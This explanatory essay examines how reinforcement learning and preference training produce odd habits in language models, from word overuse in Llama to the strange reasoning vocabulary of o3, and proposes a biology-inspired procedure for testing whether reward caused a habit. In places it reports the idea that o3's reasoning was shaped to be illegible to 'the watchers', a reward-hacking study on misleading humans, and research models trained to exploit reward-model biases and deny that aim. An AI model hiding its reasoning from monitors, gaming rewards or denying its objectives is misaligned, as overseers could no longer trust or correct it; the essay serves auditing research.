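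In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) then looked for the stage of training at which such words become common. Meta publishes its Llama models from before and after preference training, in which people choose the better of two answers and the model learns to write more like the preferred ones. Llama's version, DPO, trains directly on the raters' choices instead of using a separate reward. Juzek and Ward gave both versions of a small Llama 3.2 model the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest.

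"Underscore" occurred 4.3 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 124.9 times in the later version's. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The 0.6 represents only one or two occurrences, so the exact ratio means little, but the later version used the word more than a hundred times. The later version used 814 words significantly more than the earlier one, and 813 of them were also more common than in the real second halves. A few of the increases had innocent explanations. For example, "radar" became more common because some of the abstracts were about radar and only the later version stayed on topic.

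The overuse must have arisen between the two versions, when Meta trained the model on example answers, tool use and safety as well as on preferences. Juzek and Ward consider the first three unlikely sources because none was known to cause overuse. That assumption looks weaker now that OpenAI has described example answers as one of the ways its models' habit of mentioning goblins spread.

Juzek and Ward ran two experiments to test whether people prefer such words. In the first, raters in India slightly preferred abstracts without the words, but the difference could have been due to chance. They clearly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had learned to associate it with AI. The researchers had also made ChatGPT insert particular words, even into abstracts where they didn't fit.

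The second experiment let the words vary naturally. Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. The researchers removed any version that contained a notorious AI word such as "delve", then selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many more of the overused words. They recruited 400 raters, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. In the 4,039 ratings left after excluding careless raters, people preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 per cent of the time.

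Juzek and Ward call this result highly significant, but their main test treats all the ratings as independent, even though they came from about 210 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and pairs, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from the 50 per cent expected by chance. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50 per cent. Chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. The preference may be real, but this is fairly weak evidence for it.

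Training would also have to amplify a preference of this size a great deal. Preference training usually treats the logarithm of the odds of a rater's choice as a difference in reward, so odds of 52.4 to 47.6 give a difference of 0.096. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty would multiply the odds of producing the abstract with more of the words, rather than the other, by exp(0.096 / 0.1), or 2.6. "Underscore" became 29 times as frequent. For the same preference to produce a 29-fold increase, β would have to be below 0.03. The comparison is rough, because the abstracts in each pair differed in many words, and Meta's own raters may have had stronger preferences.

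"Nuanced" doesn't fit the explanation well either. It had the largest increase of any word, but raters preferred the abstract with more of the overused words in only 46.6 per cent of pairs where that abstract contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent of the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after seeing the results, and raters may recently have come to distrust the word.

The researchers suggest that hurried raters may take certain words as a sign of quality. In that case, training would have rewarded the words themselves. But raters may instead prefer a polished style that happens to contain them, and comparisons of whole abstracts can't distinguish between these explanations.

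### The odd vocabulary of o3

A stranger habit, whose cause is still unsettled, appears in the written reasoning of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. Phrases such as "vantage illusions parted" interrupt otherwise readable English, and words like "disclaim" sometimes recur ten or more times in a short passage. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary human text. It proposes six explanations, several of which could be true at once. The last column of the table restates each explanation in terms of purpose.

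| Explanation | What it predicts | Purpose of the words |
|---|---|---|
| A more efficient private language | Removing the words does serious damage | Reward cause and current use |
| Accidental association with successful reasoning | Removing them does little or no damage | None |
| A break from repetitive thinking | The words come in long runs, and removing them does some damage | Reward cause and current use |
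| Concealment from human readers | The words are more common when the model expects people to check its reasoning | Represented aim |
| Drift | Making the model write normally costs nothing | None |
| A clash between learned habits | The words appear mainly on unusual problems and don't increase greatly during training | None |

o3 used the word "marinade" slightly less often in tests of whether it would misbehave, where it had the most to hide, than in answers to science questions. In the misbehaviour tests, the word was 6,943 times as frequent as in human text. The lower rate in those tests is evidence against the idea that the word helped to conceal o3's reasoning. The essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* nevertheless argues that this reasoning was optimised to be illegible to "the watchers", a term o3 often uses, and suggests that it may have formed under adversarial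 pressure.

Better evidence about "watchers" comes from a March 2026 post for OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined copies of o3 from different points in the reinforcement learning that improved its abilities. Early copies rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator", but later copies used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever was checking or scoring the model. "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, came to stand for various things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. Words with such consistent meanings could be part of a useful shorthand, but meanings can also drift without any benefit.

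The post treats "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" separately, as words that sometimes appear when o3's reasoning breaks down. Schoen works at Apollo Research, and a colleague quoted in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* thinks he has probably read more raw model reasoning than anyone else. Schoen has since reported that the long repetitions were far rarer before o3's safety training, which included practice on example reasoning. If so, reward for solving problems can't fully explain them. OpenAI has released only a few of the earlier transcripts, so outsiders can't easily check this.

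Accidental association with reward also remains a plausible explanation. According to a Meta report on a coding model, quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's essay, gibberish usually lowers reward and fades early in training, but can increase later when successful rollouts happen to contain it.

The most direct test would be to delete the odd words partway through o3's reasoning, let it continue, and see whether its answers get worse. Neither the essay nor the post reports this test, and ordinary users can't run it because they see only summaries of o3's reasoning. Another commenter on the essay expects the answers to get only slightly worse, which the editing itself could also cause.

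### What outsiders can find out

Anyone with access to a deployed model can measure how often a habit occurs, which versions of the model have it and which instructions bring it out. While the Nerdy personality was available, for example, an outsider could have asked ChatGPT the same thousand questions with and without it, and repeated this with each new model. They would probably have found that Nerdy answers contained far more goblins and that the numbers were rising. But they could not have discovered the part that training played without the scores of individual rollouts, copies of the model from partway through training and the example answers, all of which OpenAI keeps private. They would naturally have concluded that instructions to be playful produce goblins.

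Juzek and Ward could learn more from Llama because Meta had published versions from before and after preference training. If developers also published a copy after each stage in between, outsiders could find the stage at which a word became common. They would still need the reward or the raters' choices to find out why.

Outsiders also have to take OpenAI's account of the goblins largely on trust, since they can't examine the reward or the datasets. And companies choose which investigations to publish. A harmless habit with an identifiable cause is easier to write about than an unexplained one, so published audits are a poor guide to how many of a model's habits were caused by the reward.

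## A procedure for testing one unexplained behaviour

An investigator who looks for an explanation of a strange habit will usually find one that fits. To guard against this, they can decide in advance what each possible explanation predicts and how closely the results must match. Biologists have developed two methods that help. One tests whether natural selection alone explains a trait. The other separates a trait's own effect on survival from the effects of traits that occur with it.

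### Selection alone and selection with other causes

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, distinguish three claims about a trait. The weakest is that natural selection played some role in its evolution, which they think is true of most traits. A stronger claim is that selection was an important cause. The strongest is that selection is a sufficient explanation and that the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than the available alternatives. Selection can be important without being sufficient. For example, if the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene, some of their offspring inherit two copies of the same version, so selection can't spread the best trait to the whole population.

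To test the strongest claim, a biologist uses an optimality model in which selection is the only evolutionary force. Orzack and Sober call such a model "censored" for this reason. The biologist then asks whether adding other causes, such as drift or genetic limits, would make the predictions significantly more accurate. If not, selection is a sufficient explanation.

An engineer can build a similar model of an agent by assuming that a habit becomes more or less frequent only because of its own effect on reward. This reward-only model fails for the warehouse robot's horn because it leaves out the narrow passage and the human drivers.

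Orzack and Sober insist that predictions must match the size of an effect as well as its direction. They describe biologists who disagreed about how well one set of sex-ratio data fitted the predictions. Two wrote that it met them "with incredible precision", while another saw "a great deal of scatter". A fourth pointed to the close fit in a graph that left out some of the more deviant data. These judgements mean little without a statistical standard for a poor fit, preferably chosen beforehand. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality* describes a similar difficulty with fig wasps, whose sex ratios are biased towards females, as theory predicts, but seldom by the predicted amount.

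The match also has to hold for individuals. About a dozen times in her life, a female digger wasp either digs a nest or enters one that another female has dug. In a New Hampshire population, the overall mix of choices was close to the predicted one, and individual females didn't differ significantly in how often they made each choice. Orzack and Sober accept this as a case of optimal behaviour. If some females had always dug and others had always entered, the average could have been the same, but selection wouldn't have explained what any one wasp did. For trained agents, the individuals are separate training runs. A theory may predict that a habit will appear in half of an agent's answers. If four runs produce agents that always show the habit and four produce agents that never do, the theory is wrong about every agent even though the average matches.

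Even an exact match is weak evidence if a rival theory predicts the same thing. Orzack and Sober cite a model of evolution without selection that gives exactly the same distribution of outcomes as one with selection. Investigators therefore have to name the rivals before deciding what would count as evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists still publish claims of optimality that don't specify any alternative.

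Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, call both the hypothesis and the method of this test seriously flawed. They object that a model of the optimum is the wrong tool for finding out whether selection was important, because that is a different question from whether a trait is optimal. An investigator of a trained agent can address this objection by asking only whether reward made the habit more frequent, not whether the habit is the best possible. Godfrey-Smith warns that a model with more causes has more adjustable parts and will usually fit existing data better, even if the extra causes are imaginary. An engineer can reduce this risk by fitting both models to some training runs and using them to predict others.

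### Separating a habit from its companions

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, developed a way to measure selection on several traits at once. They were responding partly to Gould and Lewontin, and offered measurement as "the best alternative to the fabrication of adaptive scenarios" (quoted in Svensson, 2023, *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*).

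For each trait i, let s(i) be the difference between its average among the survivors and its average in the whole population before selection. Let P(i, j) be the covariance between traits i and j, which measures how far they vary together. Then

s(i) = b(1) × P(i, 1) + b(2) × P(i, 2) + … + b(n) × P(i, n),

where b(j) is the direct effect of trait j on relative fitness when the other traits stay constant. There is one such equation for each trait, and solving them together gives all the direct effects. This is the same calculation as an ordinary multiple regression.

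One of Lande and Arnold's examples uses 94 bugs found on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, 39 of them alive. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger 2001) gives the figures in standard deviations. The survivors' average thorax size was 0.06 below the average for all the bugs, a difference that could easily be chance. But the direct effect of a larger thorax was +0.58, and that of longer wings was −0.74. Bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have long wings, with a correlation of 0.71. Average thorax size therefore rose by 0.58 through its own effect and fell by 0.71 × 0.74 = 0.53 through the wings. It fell by another 0.12 through two other body measurements, which leaves −0.07, the observed figure apart from rounding. Comparing the average thorax size of the survivors with that of the other bugs would have missed one of the strongest effects in the data.

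When applied to reward instead of survival, the method can separate the effect of a word from the effect of the style it appears in. Suppose half of a chatbot's outputs are playful, and creature words occur in 40 per cent of playful outputs and 10 per cent of the others. The table gives the reward under two possible rules.

| Type of output | Share of outputs | Reward for playfulness alone | Reward if creature words also earn 0.2 |
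|---|---|---|---|
| Playful, with a creature word | 20% | 1 | 1.2 |
| Playful, without one | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Not playful, with a creature word | 5% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Not playful, without one | 45% | 0 | 0 |

When only playfulness earns reward, outputs with creature words average 20 / 25 = 0.8 and those without average 30 / 75 = 0.4. Within each style, the word has no effect on reward, so its direct effect in the regression is exactly zero despite the gap of 0.4. If the word itself earns 0.2, the averages are 1.0 and 0.4, so the gap grows to 0.6 and the direct effect is 0.2.

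Both rules make creature words more common, but by different amounts, so an investigator who predicts only an increase can't tell them apart. This example uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β = 0.1. If only playfulness earns reward, nearly every output becomes playful, and the share of outputs with creature words rises from 25 to 40 per cent, which was their original share among playful outputs. If using a creature word also earns a reward of 0.2, the odds of one appearing in a playful output are multiplied by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or 7.4, and the share rises to 83 per cent.

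The regression needs a complete list of traits and accurate measurements of them. Suppose only playfulness is rewarded, but the program that labels outputs as playful is wrong at random one time in ten. The regression then gives creature words a false direct effect of 0.16, because their presence helps predict playfulness that the labels miss. Omitting a trait causes the same kind of error. *BiasReducer* (2026) offers a starting list of seven attributes that affect the scores of reward models (networks that imitate human judgements): length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

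Svensson describes another problem, which arises when one trait affects fitness through another. If "goblin" is part of what makes an output playful, a regression that holds playfulness constant removes the effect it should measure. Biologists address such problems by changing the trait directly. In long-tailed widowbirds, males with longer tails might have attracted more mates only because healthy males grew longer tails. Malte Andersson cut the tails of some males, glued extra length onto others, and showed that longer tails increased mating success.

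### The steps in order

The procedure for a trained agent has six steps, ordered from least to most work. Researchers have published examples of most steps separately, but applying the whole sequence to a single behaviour is a proposal.

1. Define the behaviour and count it. OpenAI did this with creature words.
2. List the rival explanations, what each predicts, and what result would rule it out. This is standard advice in biology and a proposal for audits of trained agents.
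3. Rescore pairs of outputs that differ only in the behaviour. Researchers have done this with reward models.
4. Follow the behaviour across checkpoints, the copies of the network that engineers save during training. OpenAI has done this with creature words and with o3's odd vocabulary.
5. Remove the behaviour from the finished agent. Researchers have done this with the Sokoban agent's circling and with written reasoning.
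6. Retrain the agent several times, with different random seeds and with altered rewards. Shao and colleagues and others altered the reward, but combining this with enough seeds to test one unexplained habit is a proposal.

The definition has to be precise enough for two people to agree on most cases. "Mentions goblins" is too broad if it includes answers to questions about folklore. A better definition would be "uses a creature as a metaphor when the user hasn't mentioned one". The investigator should settle on the definition before looking at any scores, since one that changes along the way can be made to fit almost any result.

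The table lists the results to expect in steps 3 to 6 for each possible origin. These predictions follow from the definitions of the origins and from the policy gradient. A habit with two origins will show a mixture of their results.

| Origin | Edited pairs | Checkpoints | Removal | Same reward, new seeds | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward cause | Higher score with the behaviour | Rises while it raises the score | Reward falls | Recurs in most runs | Stops rising if it no longer earns reward |
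| Carried along | No gain from the behaviour | Rises with its companion | No loss if the companion stays | Recurs if its companion does | Stops rising if the companion earns nothing |
| Inherited from the base model | No gain | Present at the start, with little change | Usually no loss | Recurs with the same base model | Remains under random reward |
| Drift | No gain | Wanders up or down | No loss | Differs between runs | Wanders under random reward too |
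| Vestigial | Gain in early rollouts only | Rises early, then persists | No loss now | Recurs if early training is similar | Doesn't develop if it never earns reward |
| Transfer | Gain only in other situations | Rises along with the rewarded version | No loss in the new situation | Usually recurs | Doesn't appear if it earns nothing elsewhere |

### Rescoring edited pairs

An investigator can test directly whether a behaviour raises the score by comparing an output with an edited copy. The investigator takes an output with a creature metaphor, replaces the metaphor with an ordinary one, and runs the original scoring program on both versions. Changing only the metaphor is hard. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), researchers cannot make a perfect edit of this kind, so they ask a language model for an approximate one.

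Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that such edits can badly distort the result. A language model that they asked to change only the sentiment of a text nearly always corrected its spelling too. Their solution is to rewrite twice. The first rewrite removes the behaviour, the second puts it back, and the investigator compares the two rewrites with each other:

effect of the behaviour = score of second rewrite − score of first rewrite.

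For example, suppose a goblin adds 0.05 to the score and tidier writing adds 0.15. An untidy answer with a goblin scores 0.60. The first rewrite removes the goblin but also tidies the answer, so it scores 0.60 − 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.70. Compared with the original, goblins would appear to lower the score by 0.10. The second rewrite restores the goblin and scores 0.75. Because both rewrites are tidy, the difference between them is 0.05, the goblin's actual effect.

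Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The accidental changes must be equally likely whether the rewrite adds or removes the behaviour, and their effect on the score must add to the other effects without interacting with them. The first condition could easily fail here. If the rewriter makes the whole answer livelier whenever it inserts a goblin, the method will attribute the effect of the liveliness to the goblin. An investigator can check for this by reading a sample of the rewrites and having a second person count the other changes.

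The method also gives separate averages for outputs that originally had the behaviour and outputs that didn't. For goblins, these could differ greatly, because mentioning a goblin may improve an answer about a game but spoil one about tax. The average for outputs that already contained goblins is more relevant to explaining why the habit grew where it first appeared.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible reasons why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then tests each reason with edits in both directions. It keeps a reason as a possible bias only if the reason passes this test and the reward model's preference conflicts with that of human judges. The second condition makes sense for finding faults in a reward model, but an investigator looking for a reward cause should drop it, since a habit may have spread precisely because people liked it.

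Editing a finished output can't detect an effect that works through later steps. If a model writes Python in its reasoning and the reward depends only on the final answer, deleting the code while keeping the answer will never change the score. In such cases the investigator has to make the edit partway through, let the model continue many times with and without it, and compare the average rewards.

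### Checkpoints and removal

Checking when a behaviour became common is an easy way to rule out some explanations. If it was as common in the base model as it is now, there is no increase to attribute to reward. If it grew while its supposed benefit was absent, that benefit can't have caused the growth. But timing alone can't show that one behaviour produced another, just as it can't for structures inside a network.

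Checkpoints also provide the variation that the regression needs. By the end of training, a habit may occur in every output, which leaves no outputs without it for comparison. With an early checkpoint that shows the habit in half its outputs, the investigator can estimate the habit's direct effect on reward while training was still acting on it. Rescoring early and late outputs separately would also reveal a vestigial habit, because its effect would be positive at first and later fall to zero.

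A regression on early outputs can show whether training was selecting for a behaviour, while a removal test on the finished agent can show whether the behaviour is useful now. Alan Grafen drew a similar distinction when he criticised Lande and Arnold's method. He argued that it detects selection in progress, while most biologists want to know what a trait is good for, which they can learn better by altering it. To study the spots on a butterfly's wing, for example, he advised adding or removing spots instead of measuring natural differences. Svensson replies that the distinction is less sharp than it seems, because a trait at its most useful value is still under selection against changes in either direction. The distinction still matters for a trained agent, because training may have stopped months ago and a habit can lose or gain a use after the last update.

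When removing the behaviour, the investigator has to leave the traits that accompany it in place and allow for losses that the removal itself causes. In the goblin example, the investigator would ban creature metaphors but still ask for a playful style. A result of "no loss" is compatible with every by-product in the table and with a vestigial habit, so this step on its own is weak evidence about the behaviour's past.

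### Retraining with several seeds

A random seed is the number that sets a computer's random choices, so runs with different seeds sample different rollouts. Suppose the warehouse robot drifts towards one side of the pillar in each run, and either side is equally likely. The chance that n runs all end on the same side is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.

Five runs agree by chance 1 time in 16, and eight runs agree 1 time in 128. If the investigator predicts beforehand that the robot will choose the left, the chance that every run matches the prediction by luck is half as large, 1 in 32 for five runs and 1 in 256 for eight.

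This calculation assumes that both variants start equally likely. Runs of a language model usually start from the same base model, which may already favour one variant. Suppose 90 per cent of the base model's answers open with a compliment, and drift leads each run to open with one either always or never. If the chance of ending with compliments equals their starting share, all five runs will agree with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or 59 per cent. Eight runs will agree 43 per cent of the time. If the runs don't drift, they will all stay near 90 per cent. Agreement between seeds is therefore poor evidence of a reward cause when the runs share a base model.

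One remedy is to repeat the experiment with base models that were trained on different text. Another is to train the base model briefly on examples until it uses each variant half the time, then begin reinforcement learning. This would make the 1-in-16 calculation valid again, but the extra training might change other behaviours.

Agreement among runs can rule out drift, but it doesn't show that reward caused the habit. The training method may push every run the same way whatever the reward, as clipping may have done when Qwen wrote more code under random reward. The investigator therefore needs a second set of runs with random reward. Suppose the habit rises in all eight ordinary runs but in only four of eight random-reward runs. If the type of reward made no difference, the four runs without a rise would all be random-reward runs about 1 time in 26. If the habit rises in all sixteen runs,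 the comparison gives no evidence that the ordinary reward was needed.

Even a habit that rises only under ordinary reward may be a by-product, like the robot's horn. To test this, a third set of runs could mask the creature metaphors by having the scoring program replace each one with an ordinary metaphor before computing the reward, leaving the model's output unchanged. Creature words would then have no direct effect on the reward, but playfulness would still earn its point. In the earlier example, the ordinary reward would take creature words to 83 per cent if they earned 0.2 and to 40 per cent if they earned nothing, while the masked reward would take them to 40 per cent in both cases. The difference between the ordinary and masked runs measures how much the words' own reward contributed.

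A behaviour can also depend on an incidental detail of the training setup. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports an attempt to repeat part of a well-known experiment on reward hacking. The hacking appeared with approximately the original setup but disappeared with a more realistic one, where training raised accuracy to more than 70 per cent. The post covers only one of the original experiment's settings, but it is a good reason to vary the setup before concluding that a reward inevitably produces a behaviour.

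### Calibration on planted aims

Nobody knows the true cause of a natural habit, so an investigator can't tell from natural cases how often the procedure gives the wrong answer. Researchers can find out by planting a cause in a model and asking other people to identify it.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this for a related problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One team trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams, who didn't know about this aim, investigated the model, and three of them discovered the aim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, which the team that failed lacked. This supports the earlier conclusion that outsiders can learn little about causes from a deployed model alone.

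*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, a later paper by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), describes how to build such a model. The researchers first trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations and needless decimal places. They then generated several answers to each of many questions, scored each answer by how many biases it exploited, and used DPO to make the model prefer the high-scoring ones. They left five biases out of the DPO stage. Finally, they trained the model to deny that it aimed to exploit the biases.

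DPO also made the model exploit the five omitted biases more often, although training had never favoured them. Ordinary training on the high-scoring answers alone generalised less well to the omitted biases. The researchers found a pattern of network activity that appeared when the model exploited several quite different biases, and also in the documents that described them. This suggests that the habits share a mechanism, as they would if the model represented exploiting reward models as an aim. However, the same pattern also appeared in ordinary text about chemistry and technology, so it is only suggestive evidence of such an aim.

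This model, which the researchers have released with its training data, would be a good test of the six steps. It has 46 habits that training favoured and five that spread without any reward of their own. An investigator who didn't know which were which could try to sort them. This would be a new use of the model, since in the existing audits people look for an unknown aim rather than explain a known habit.

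In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and opposition to AI regulation, each in four models with different training. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with its best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

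Success depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent identified up to 86.6 per cent of behaviours that models had learned from written descriptions, but it gained far less on models that had learned from example conversations. Behaviours that arise through reward are probably more like the second group, since no document describes them. A success rate measured on easy planted behaviours could therefore make a procedure look much more reliable than it is.

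Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the results measure missed discoveries better than false alarms. To calibrate a test for by-products, researchers would have to plant by-products too. Using existing techniques, they could train some models with a reward for creature words and others with a reward for playfulness alone. They could then choose pairs in which the words ended up equally common and ask investigators which model in each pair was rewarded for using them.

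### Cost and inconclusive results

The first five steps require no retraining, and they will often narrow the possible explanations enough to make it unnecessary. Retraining with eight seeds for each of the ordinary, random and masked rewards takes 24 runs, which may be too expensive for a large model. If retraining is still needed, engineers can start the runs from a saved copy of the model. If only the last 5 per cent of reinforcement learning remains, 24 short runs use about as much compute as 1.2 full ones. But all the runs inherit whatever happened before the copy was saved, so they can't test a cause that had already finished acting by then.

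Experiments on smaller models take even less compute. Researchers can also train a small set of added weights and leave the rest of the network unchanged, as in AuditBench. But a small model may not develop the habit, or may develop it for a different reason. For instance, random reward helped the larger Qwen mathematics model much sooner than the smaller one. An experiment on a small model can show that a cause is possible, but engineers still have to check its predictions against the large model's checkpoints.

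Failing to find a reward cause doesn't prove there is none, because the investigator may have tested the wrong situations or the effect may be too small to see. But a well-designed test can put a limit on the size of any effect it missed. Suppose the differences in score between edited pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 1,600 pairs, the average is accurate to about ±0.01. If the measured effect is zero and β is 0.1, the word's own reward could have multiplied its odds by at most exp(0.01 / 0.1), or about 1.1. Tripling the odds would have needed an effect of 0.11, so something else must explain most of the rise. The limit applies only to the kinds of output the investigator tested. It also depends on the penalty, because without one even a tiny effect can build up over enough updates.

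Calibration would show how much to trust a negative result. Suppose half of all unexplained habits have a reward cause, and the procedure wrongly reports a reward cause for 10 per cent of the other half. If it detects 80 per cent of real reward causes, a habit that tests negative has an 82 per cent chance of being a by-product. If it detects only 36 per cent, roughly the rate at which the AuditBench agent succeeded by conversation alone, the chance is 58 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent assumed before testing.

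Some biologists have concluded from similar difficulties that explanations by selection are untestable, because anyone can replace a failed explanation with another. Orzack and Sober answer that explanations without selection would then be untestable too, since stories about drift and constraint are just as easy to invent. By-product explanations are also easy to invent, so an investigator who says that a habit was carried along by a rewarded behaviour should be able to identify that behaviour and show that the habit stops spreading when the behaviour no longer earns reward.
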